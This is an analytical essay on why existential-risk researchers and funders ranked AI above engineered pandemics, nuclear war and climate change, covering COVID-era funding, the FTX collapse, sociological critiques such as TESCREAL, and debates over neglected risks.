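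Someone designing a pathogen could combine harmful features that would be very unlikely to appear together in nature. Scientists have already recreated polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox. According to 80,000 Hours, the materials and equipment to reconstruct or engineer a pathogen cost less than $50,000, and some companies that sell DNA do not screen their customers. On this view, COVID-19 is a poor guide to how much damage an engineered virus could do.

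The distinction is less clear if COVID came from a laboratory. Ord thinks credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it did. He was surprised that people seemed not to care, and that research to make pathogens deadlier or more contagious continued much as before. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, COVID is evidence about accidents in risky research, which are also part of the danger Ord ranked second only to AI.

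The difference between natural and engineered diseases cannot explain why AI ranks above engineered ones. 80,000 Hours ranks AI higher because it estimates that AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and because AI safety is more neglected. It calls pandemics only "somewhat less pressing" than AI and admits that the danger from AI is more speculative. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* doubts that even engineered diseases pose a significant extinction risk, and argues that if they don't, AI and several other causes should rank higher.

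### Whether governments made pandemics less neglected

The field also had reason to stay with AI because a surge of public money would have made pandemics less neglected, and so a poorer choice for donors even if the danger from them had grown.

SoGive, a group that analyses charities for donors, predicted that COVID would attract many new donors to work on existential biological risks, which would make SoGive less likely to recommend giving there. Between June and August 2020 it interviewed people at four organisations: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, CSER, a biosecurity programme at Stanford and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They had seen little new money for the worst risks. The Johns Hopkins Center reported a modest increase in donors, mostly effective altruists, who wanted to support its COVID response. SoGive concluded instead that the cause had become, if anything, slightly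 more attractive to donors. Its evidence was four informal conversations early in the pandemic, with organisations that had an interest in seeming short of money.

The US government's later decisions are a better test. In March 2021 President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years to protect Americans from future pandemics. Common Dreams (2021) reported that by August Democrats were considering major cuts to the proposal. In September the White House published a larger plan, which would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, with $15 billion requested first (Buntz, 2021).

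Much of the money was supposed to come from the Build Back Better Act, a package of social and climate spending. The first version had $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Democrats then cut the whole bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. In The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins worried that, without funding, the White House plan would be "a smart unfunded mandate". Senator Joe Manchin blocked the bill, and the smaller law that eventually replaced it left out the $30 billion.

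The Biden administration asked for pandemic preparedness funding again in 2022, requesting $88.2 billion over five years, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The next year's request fell to $20 billion over five years, according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024). In December 2022, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023) describes as the first set of broad reforms to pandemic policy since COVID began. But the act mainly changed policy and did not supply the tens of billions Biden had wanted.

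Biosecurity experts had expected governments to panic, spend heavily and then lose interest. Ord said that "we didn't even see a panic stage" and that spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Even so, 80,000 Hours estimates that annual US biodefence spending rose from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. It calls the increase modest, though the sum is more than 300 times what Open Philanthropy committed to biosecurity in 2024. But most of this spending has other purposes, and 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* says existing work often overlooks disasters large enough to threaten civilisation.

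The predicted surge therefore left work on the worst pandemics almost as neglected as before. By the field's own criteria, that neglect was a reason to shift slightly towards biosecurity, but biosecurity did not have to overtake AI, which had far less government money to begin with.

### The Bankman-Fried brothers' campaign

One large donor, FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, did put pandemics first. He also worried about AI and nuclear war, but he was particularly afraid of a virus deadlier than COVID. In July 2020 his brother Gabe, who had been working for a member of Congress, founded a lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics. It raised more than $22 million in 2021, mostly from Sam, according to Fortune (2023).

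Diamond, in *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, calculated that the brothers and their network had spent at least $70 million on the cause between October 2021 and November 2022. That is more than twice what Open Philanthropy committed to biosecurity in all of 2024, although much of it went into politics:

- $12 million supported a California ballot measure to strengthen public health and test for new viruses. It lacked support, and its backers postponed it to 2024.
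- More than $11 million supported Carrick Flynn, a biosecurity researcher, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. He received less than 19% of the vote.
- More than $1 million paid for lobbying in Washington by at least 26 lobbyists.

The brothers had wanted Congress to spend $30 billion on pandemic prevention. In 2022 the journalist Theodore Schleifer wrote that the effort had "basically failed". Some people in Washington suspected that Sam was using the cause to win friends who could help him with cryptocurrency rules. One of the family's pandemic advisers told Diamond that he thought Gabe was sincere but did not know what to make of Sam.

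The FTX Future Fund gave more directly to biosecurity, including $10 million to HelixNano, a company developing new coronavirus vaccines, and $1.5 million for research at Stanford. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's leaders resigned and warned that they probably could not pay many of the grants they had promised (Fortune, *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, 2022). ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, returned the $1.6 million it had received from a family foundation for reporting on pandemics (ProPublica, 2022). Stanford later decided to return its FTX gifts, which totaled about $5.5 million and were mostly for pandemic research (Fortune, 2023).

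COVID had moved a good deal of money towards biosecurity, but existential-risk research lost its biggest new source of funding for pandemic work when FTX collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and AI began to attract far more public attention. If FTX had survived, AI's lead in the grant records after 2022 might have been smaller.

### New work, much the same estimates

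COVID changed how the field works on pandemics more than how highly it ranks them as a risk. It showed that governments could run short of masks and that diseases spread through the air more easily than epidemiologists had thought. Much of the work that effective altruists now recommend would protect against any pathogen, even an unknown one. SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater. Blueprint Biosecurity calculated that supplying the world's essential workers with reusable respirators would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund works on the danger of bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists publicised this danger in December 2024.

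COVID-19 hardly changed estimates of the existential risk from pandemics. SoGive thought it had made no material difference. Ord was unsure whether the risk was now higher or lower than his earlier estimate of 1 in 30. Scientists had produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. But health agencies performed worse than he had expected, and countries cooperated for only a few months before political divisions took over. He also thought that language models might help more people make biological weapons.

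Estimates of extinction risk from both natural and engineered pathogens were lower in the 2022 tournament than in the 2008 Oxford survey. The two had different participants, and the tournament's estimates for AI were also lower, so the difference is not evidence that COVID made people less afraid of disease.

### Whether the field ignored the evidence

A critic can read this as a sign that the field was not following evidence, because its priorities stayed in the same order after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and AI had caused no deaths on that scale. John Halstead asked in *How well did EA-funded biorisk organisations do on Covid?* whether anyone had reviewed the performance of the biosecurity groups that effective altruists had funded.

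The usual reply is that the field had already expected such a pandemic. Open Philanthropy had called biosecurity a top priority in 2015, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, boasted of having supported pandemic work long before COVID, according to The American Prospect. In 2008 the median participant in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1% a year, and the chance of such a pandemic within 12 years was:

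1 − 0.4^(12/92) ≈ 11%

COVID came somewhat early by that estimate, which is a reason to expect more natural pandemics. But the same participants put the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic at 0.05%. Doubling that gives 0.1%, only a fiftieth of the 5% they gave for AI. The reply is therefore sound about natural pandemics and extinction, but a correct forecast about disease is not evidence that the estimate for AI was right.

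It is weaker on how governments would behave. Ord had written in his book that a clear and present danger would unite humanity, but COVID did so only briefly. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had advised effective altruists in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argued that if a pandemic did not lead governments to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous, a smaller disaster was unlikely to lead them to restrain AI. That research has few defenders and little commercial value, whereas AI has enormous commercial backing.

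People who replied to Soares thought he was generalising from one case. Governments had dealt with the Y2K computer bug, tracked asteroids and helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One reader wrote that campaigners normally expect a major law to take six to ten years, and another had found it easy to influence pandemic policy in Britain.

Together, these arguments could make AI's position almost impossible to challenge, because heavy public spending on pandemics would have been a reason to put private money into AI, while weak spending became a reason to worry more about AI. But different people made the two arguments, and Soares wanted people to rely less on governments, not to work less on disease. SoGive, which had made the neglectedness argument before it was clear how much governments would spend, changed its view in favour of biosecurity when the spending did not come.

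## Sociological explanations for the dominance of AI

Researchers who put AI first usually defend the choice with arguments about machines. Several critics, some of them from inside the field, explain it by looking at the people who made it: what the founders hoped for, who paid them, whom they recruited and whose writing they read. Their explanations name four main causes:

| Proposed cause | How it would have put AI first | What would count against it |
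|---|---|---|
| The founders' transhumanism | People who hoped technology would transform humanity studied the technologies they hoped for | Founders with the same hopes ranked another danger first |
| A few technology donors | Rich people from the computer industry paid for work on AI, and researchers followed the money | Interest in AI came before the money, or outlasted it |
| Recruitment from computing and philosophy | Recruits chose the danger that suited their skills | People with the same training elsewhere took little interest |
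| A closed network | People read, cited and hired each other, so they came to agree without new evidence | Outsiders reached the same ranking |

### The founders' hopes for technology

Many of the field's founders were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. Beard and Torres divide the field's research into three "waves" and put this outlook at the centre of the first, which began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. The second wave came from effective altruism and longtermism after 2009. The third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and its research focuses more on global systems and less on ethics. The waves overlap, since many scholars have worked in more than one and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones.

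Transhumanists looked forward to technologies that could also do great harm. Gene editing, for example, might halt ageing but also help somebody make an unnaturally dangerous pathogen. According to Beard and Torres, people who studied the benefits of such technologies in the late 1990s gradually noticed the dangers. Bill Joy proposed giving up some kinds of research in response. But transhumanists needed the technologies to reach the future they wanted, so they had a reason to study how to develop them safely.

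Transhumanist hopes are a good explanation for why the early field worried so much about machines that did not exist. But something else must have moved AI ahead of nanotechnology, because Bostrom had these hopes and still ranked nanotechnology first in 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had them too, and he mostly looked forward to people and machines merging.

Science fiction might partly explain AI's dominance. Beard and Torres think that reading it early in life influenced many scholars in the field, and they trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", which leads people to dismiss dull scenarios as far-fetched. But novelists have also written about plague, as in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), and nuclear war, as in Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, so a taste for good stories would not favour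 AI in particular.

### Danger as lost future value

In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released in 2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's definition of its subject tilts it towards AI. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think the world is better the more well-being it contains, so they favour creating many happy people. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future.

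On this approach, the worst thing about an existential catastrophe is the loss of future value, and the deaths of living people matter much less. Bostrom's later work counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out the odd consequence that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

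Cremer and Kemp trace the focus on AI to the belief that nearly all value lies in the far future. If so, a disaster from which humanity recovers matters little compared with one that ends it. Researchers therefore ask whether each danger could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future, and to answer they have to imagine how it would happen. Climate data rule out many of the possible scenarios, but nobody has data on a superintelligent machine, so scenarios about AI are much harder to rule out. AI is then classed as a direct risk, and climate change as one that only makes other risks worse. Cremer and Kemp warned that a field looking for "the one hazard to kill them all" would end up writing science fiction.

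They would prefer to ask how much each process adds to the total chance of extinction, given everything else happening. For example, a programme to cool the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere may not look like a global catastrophic threat, but temperatures would rise very quickly if a nuclear war stopped it for a long time.

The 2022 tournament supports the first part of the argument. Superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction but nuclear weapons first for catastrophe, so focusing on extinction does change which danger comes first. The part about stories is weaker, because there was no more data on nanotechnology than on AI, yet the field lost interest in it. AI's first place also does not depend on counting lost future value, which the tournament's definition of extinction left out.

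Cremer and Kemp used citation counts as evidence of the approach's influence. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. Bostrom's papers had been available for much longer, but they still had about five times as many citations per paper per year.

They also thought the approach explained why people who feared AI so rarely proposed stopping it. A techno-utopian future depends on advanced technology, and many in the field assumed that nobody could prevent its development anyway. They noted that Ord's book rated AI the greatest risk but recommended research on safe AI rather than a halt. Their description fits the field less well now. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends slow development until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. It also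 rejects the techno-utopian case for haste on its own terms, arguing that even if humanity loses a galaxy for every year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct.

### Donors and dissent

Cremer and Kemp listed the donors behind the field's main institutions, several of whom had made fortunes in technology. According to their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks by December 2021. Not all of the AI money was for work on existential risk.

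Sums like these gave donors the power to shape the field, and people at ALLFED later lost their jobs because a donor turned to AI. But other people also influenced donors, and had to persuade Karnofsky before Open Philanthropy provided its money. Donors have not fully controlled even institutions close to them. Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board, yet CSER has appointed specialists in volcanoes and health security.

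Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent the publication of a paper she had written with Kemp, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. She and Kemp had taken the paper through 28 versions and shown it to more than 20 reviewers. Some people told her privately that anyone who criticised leading effective altruists might lose grants from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether these fears were justified, but she thought no field could be free while its members had such fears.

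Several funders replied beneath her post. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against anyone in funding decisions. A third person wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Open Philanthropy later paid for the literature survey by Jehn and colleagues, which is better evidence than these promises that the fears were groundless, though the survey's criticism of the focus on AI was milder than Cremer and Kemp's.

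Other readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reception. One complained that it tried to cover too much and often asserted points without arguing for them, for example by dismissing the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without discussing the case for it. The same reader thought funders had a responsibility not to spread bad and harmful arguments, but admitted that people who accept the prevailing view will find it hard to tell bad criticism from good. Others objected strongly to giving funders that role.

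That exchange suggests how donors could narrow a field without threatening anyone. A grantmaker convinced that AI is the greatest danger will sincerely find many arguments against that view weak, and will fund fewer of the people who make them. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Recruits and their network

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their hypothetical example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Papers on the community's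 forums then give the student ideas for making the models safer.

Shazeda Ahmed described the study on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. To find out who worked on AI safety, she and her colleagues began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund's grants, and they also interviewed people. Most recruits had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. They tended to read the same few books, including *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations.

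Ahmed also cited work by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public" effective altruism, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" concerned with AI and transhumanist ideas. On this account, people join for the public causes and later take up the core ones. The survey result that highly engaged members rate AI higher fits that claim, but it could also be because good arguments persuaded them over time, or because people who already cared about AI were more likely to stay.

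The study describes how the community sustains itself, but not why existential-risk researchers put AI first. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, and they began with people one donor had selected. Biosecurity researchers also have fellowships, favourite books and common funders. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether such features favoured AI or would have sustained any cause that acquired them first.

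The recruits' disciplines are similarly hard to interpret, because an organisation that has already chosen to focus on AI will hire programmers. Training in computing was not enough to make people worry about AI, since most of the AI researchers Karnofsky consulted had not thought much about the danger.

Some people close to AI safety also suspect that social networks shaped views on AI. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog called people's views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they had spread through friends and popular writing more than through independent thought, but added that this is true of other subjects too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, researchers avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

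Members of the network broadly agree that AI matters, but their published estimates of the danger differ widely, so any agreement the network produces is limited. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were longtermists or called themselves effective altruists. Many seemed to want a place where people would take their worries seriously.

### The TESCREAL account

The broadest explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the three waves. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humanity's descendants to settle space in new, "posthuman" forms. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists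 belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, discriminatory attitudes from that movement are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can test such systems for safety.

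DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* aims to explain how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal of AI research. Why people who study catastrophes fear AI more than pandemics is a different question. A possible link is that the beliefs behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence also make people think AI is powerful enough either to save or to destroy humanity.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that such a link exists. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who a medieval peasant would think agree about nearly everything. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly compares Andreessen, who presents technology as a source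 of moral progress, with Yudkowsky's institute, which warns that the same power could end humanity.

Andreessen's example shows the limits of this explanation. If the same beliefs lead one person to fear AI and another to welcome it without reservation, they may explain why both talk about AI, but not why one of them fears it. Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres rejects all seven ideas and supports a moratorium on AI research.

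Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of future generations, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is mostly right for people who expect the danger soon. Values still matter when the danger is unlikely or distant, because the case for putting AI first then depends much more on giving weight to future people.

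A history of ideas would also need more evidence to serve as a causal explanation. If Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, people with the attitudes they describe should be more likely to favour AI than others in the same jobs. Showing that an idea came from a discredited movement does not establish that, since people can adopt the idea for reasons quite different from the movement's.

### Where social and evidential explanations differ

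The rival explanation is that people focused on AI risk because of the arguments and evidence. It often predicts the same things as the social explanations, since people learn arguments from their friends, and donors fund work they find convincing. The predictions differ in a few cases.

Concern about AI long predates donors' money, so donors did not originate it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a catastrophe of machine dominance was coming nearer as machines became more capable. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger more than a decade before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. Donors may still explain much of the concern's growth, because the field had few paid AI jobs before they arrived.

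The AI safety community lost some of its funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022, but Ahmed and colleagues observed that it was "still going strong" afterwards. This was only a partial test of the community's dependence on money, because Open Philanthropy and other donors remained. Ahmed also said on the podcast that the people most certain of disaster, who want to stop AI development, are not particularly well funded. If belief simply followed money, they should have been the first to moderate their views.

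The comparison with nanotechnology is more informative. In the 2000s, nanotechnology appealed to many of the same people as AI and worried them about as much. AI then improved rapidly while nanotechnology did not, and existential-risk researchers turned their attention to AI. Transhumanism cannot explain this shift. Donors' influence might, but Open Philanthropy passed over nanotechnology largely because of the state of the technology.

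Few of the tournament's superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, but they also ranked AI first as a cause of extinction. This is evidence against the closed-network explanation, which predicts that outsiders would not share the ranking. Arguing with AI experts is unlikely to have persuaded them, because few participants changed their minds. However, the superforecasters thought the danger much smaller than the experts did, and most mentions of existential hazards at the United Nations still concern nuclear war.

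If evidence matters, opinions should also change after new results. Ahmed's account of such a change is useful because she is critical of the community. She said that many sceptics on its fringes suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT appeared, although she regarded the release as a marketing stunt. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* argued that the Pope and the UN might have issued the same warnings about AI without the AI safety community, because the technology was improving so fast and films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines among the public.

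The tests favour evidence and argument as the reason people took AI seriously as an extinction risk and stayed with it when they gave up on nanotechnology. Social causes better explain the scale and speed of the shift. Even effective altruists wanted, on average, a more even split than the funders chose. Open Philanthropy made its decision before most of the striking results, partly on the advice of Karnofsky's close friends.

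### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if these causes are real, they do not show that the belief is false. A person may worry about AI because their friends do and still be right. To refute the belief, a critic has to find an error in the argument or evidence about AI, as Karnofsky tried to do in 2012 with his distinction between tools and agents.

Social explanations affect how much weight other people's opinions deserve. In a hypothetical network, 90% of members would call AI the greatest danger if it were, and 80% would do so even if it were not, because they copy each other. Hearing one member say this should multiply the odds that AI is the greatest danger by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If the corresponding figures for outsiders were 60% and 20%, hearing one outsider say it should triple the odds. Hearing a hundred more members agree might add little, because their opinions are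 not independent.

The critics' agreement also counts for less because their accounts are not fully independent. Torres helped write two of the main accounts, and Cremer and Kemp cite one of them for their history of the field.

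## The dispute over neglect of biological, nuclear and climate risk

People who say that AI has crowded out other dangers may mean that existential-risk researchers and their donors pay little attention to dangers such as nuclear war, or that the world as a whole does too little about them. The first can be true without the second. Climate change, for example, receives almost none of the field's grants, yet philanthropists spent at least $9 billion on it in 2023, far more than on AI safety. Beard and colleagues also cite a 2022 World Economic Forum survey in which leaders outside the field ranked environmental problems as the top five threats over the next ten years.

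A government can spend billions on influenza vaccines and still do very little about a virus designed to kill everyone. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the money from outside the field helps against the worst disasters.

### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

80,000 Hours estimates that the US government spends $27 billion a year on biodefence, about 400 times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025. But most of the government's money has other purposes, so people who accept the same figures can disagree about whether biosecurity is well funded or badly neglected.

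Those who want more spending argue that the danger is growing. In his preface to Beard and colleagues' book, Martin Rees wrote that an engineered pandemic at least as damaging as COVID-19 could occur at any time, and that such a pandemic was becoming more likely and potentially more severe. He worried that new tools would let a small group, or even one person, cause a global disaster. Gene sequencing had become a million times cheaper in 20 years, though reading a genome is much easier than building a pathogen.

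Mirror life is a newer worry. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium, and the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

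In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* and asked researchers not to create them unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves. The group thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away.

Mirror life supports the case for a specialised biosecurity field, because general vaccine and disease surveillance programmes would not be designed for it. It is a weaker argument for a much larger budget. Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and hardly anyone has a commercial reason to try, so agreement among scientists and funders might prevent most of the danger cheaply.

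AI could also help people misuse ordinary biology. Luca Righetti estimated that it might make epidemics started by lone attackers several times more likely. His estimate concerned a virus about as complex as influenza, so it supports more spending on epidemics but does not show that extinction has become more likely.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments have grown at least fivefold since 2024, so the field has not turned away from biology in absolute terms. Biology looks neglected mainly compared with AI, which received several times as much funding.

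### Nuclear war after the MacArthur Foundation

Nuclear war is the clearest case of a danger that lost a major donor. The American MacArthur Foundation spent $100 million on the subject between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. It wanted to eliminate the world's stockpiles of material that could be used in nuclear weapons. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million programme, and it made its last grant payments at the end of 2023, as it reported in *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges*.

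The foundation did not give AI as its reason. A 2020 evaluation found that the groups it funded had developed credible policies, contributed to small reductions in nuclear material and helped to keep governments talking. But the evaluators saw no realistic path to the foundation's larger goals, which included a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* gives a more ambitious target of ending production and eliminating stockpiles by 2025.

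This gives funders only weak evidence that nuclear risk is hard to reduce, because $100 million was never likely to persuade every nuclear power to give up its stockpile. The evaluation suggests that smaller improvements were possible.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, with about $15 million, or nearly a third, coming from MacArthur. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* put MacArthur's share at nearly 60% in a single year. Both figures could be right, since annual totals vary widely. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. Unless late reporting explains the drop, funding had fallen well before MacArthur's final payments.

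New donors replaced part of the money. Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year, so Toma expected a shortfall of about $5 million after 2023. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* estimated a shortfall of more than $7 million. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another American foundation, organised a consortium of donors with up to $10.2 million. The foundation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) names Longview and Founders Pledge, which both have close ties to effective altruism, among the first members. Donors to existential-risk research were therefore funding nuclear work after one of that work's traditional supporters had left.

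The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12, worth $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology got $600,000 to study how inspectors could check that nobody has put nuclear weapons in space. The University of Wisconsin–Madison got $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at more than $68 million. The grants cover about 8% of that amount. This is good evidence that work on nuclear risk could use more money, although the estimate comes from a funder that is looking for donors.

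AI did not start the decline. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of foundations that made grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. The Cold War had ended, some donors doubted that their grants had helped to end it, and others turned to terrorism and civil wars. Persbo and Seyle also blame arms-control specialists for attracting few new people and ideas. Both work for PAX sapiens, a member of the new consortium, so they have an interest in showing that nuclear work needs new donors. But the count they cite begins long before AI became a priority for anyone in philanthropy.

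The case for more nuclear funding rests partly on recent events. Toma pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the growth of China's arsenal and the approaching end of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian weapons. New START has since expired, and Longview reports that no replacement is under negotiation. Toma feared that experts would leave the profession just as governments needed them.

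Government spending makes it hard to say how neglected nuclear risk is. Toma contrasts private funding with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends. Believers in deterrence would say much of that money prevents war, while supporters of disarmament would say some of it makes war more dangerous. 80,000 Hours has guessed that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. If so, the $42 million that Toma expected from private donors after MacArthur left would be between 0.4% and 4% of the total.

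Even with large public budgets, private groups can do things that governments can't. Longview pays for unofficial talks between major powers when official diplomacy has stopped, and for proposals that officials can use when politics allows. Toma thinks private organisations also need to act as a check on governments, whose aims may conflict with the safety of people elsewhere.

### "Climate Endgame" and Halstead's reply

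*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) made the most prominent argument for studying climate change as a possible cause of human extinction. It argued that scientists had studied the worst outcomes too little to rule them out, but it did not estimate how likely extinction was. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and war. International targets had drawn research towards warming of 1.5 to 2 °C, and climate scientists tended to avoid sounding alarmist.

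Kemp and colleagues gave four reasons for concern:

- Climate change contributed to the fall of past societies and to each of the five great mass extinctions.
- It could set off other disasters, such as war or new diseases.
- Several smaller failures, for example of harvests and banks, could happen together and bring down systems that would survive any one of them.
- A hotter world would make it harder for people to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

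They were also interested in disasters that most people would survive. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity and severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and used a separate term for losses of 10%.

John Halstead wrote a report of several hundred pages on whether climate change threatens humanity's long-term future. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* notes that 19 experts vetted it. He struggled to build a model in which the direct effects of climate change had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. His best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe through indirect effects, mainly war between major powers, was also about 1 in 100,000. He found it hard to get the risk above 1 in 1,000, Ord's figure for climate change.

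The two sides expect fairly similar temperatures. Kemp and colleagues cited a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100 on the current path. Halstead thought 2.7 °C was the most likely result of current policy and gave warming of 4 °C about a 5% chance. They disagree more about warming above that range. One simulation suggests that enough carbon dioxide could break up a type of low cloud that cools the Earth, adding about 8 °C. Kemp and colleagues wrote that concentrations could approach the necessary level by the end of the century. Halstead put that level at about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times the concentration when he wrote, and found it difficult to imagine how emissions would now raise concentrations that far.

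The evidence on food from Kemp and colleagues and from Halstead conflicts less than it seems. Kemp and colleagues report that the yearly chance of the four main maize-growing regions losing more than 10% of their production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Halstead replied to such concerns with projections in which people eat more on average than today even at 4 °C, because farming improves. Average consumption could rise while bad years become more dangerous, especially for poor countries that import food.

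The largest difference is over war and political collapse. If emissions and population are fairly high, around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by about 2070, compared with 30 million now. Kemp and colleagues found that many of these places are in politically fragile states. Halstead doubted that climate change would be an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China, though he thought it might matter more between India and Pakistan. He concluded that anyone worried about such wars should work directly on relations between the countries.

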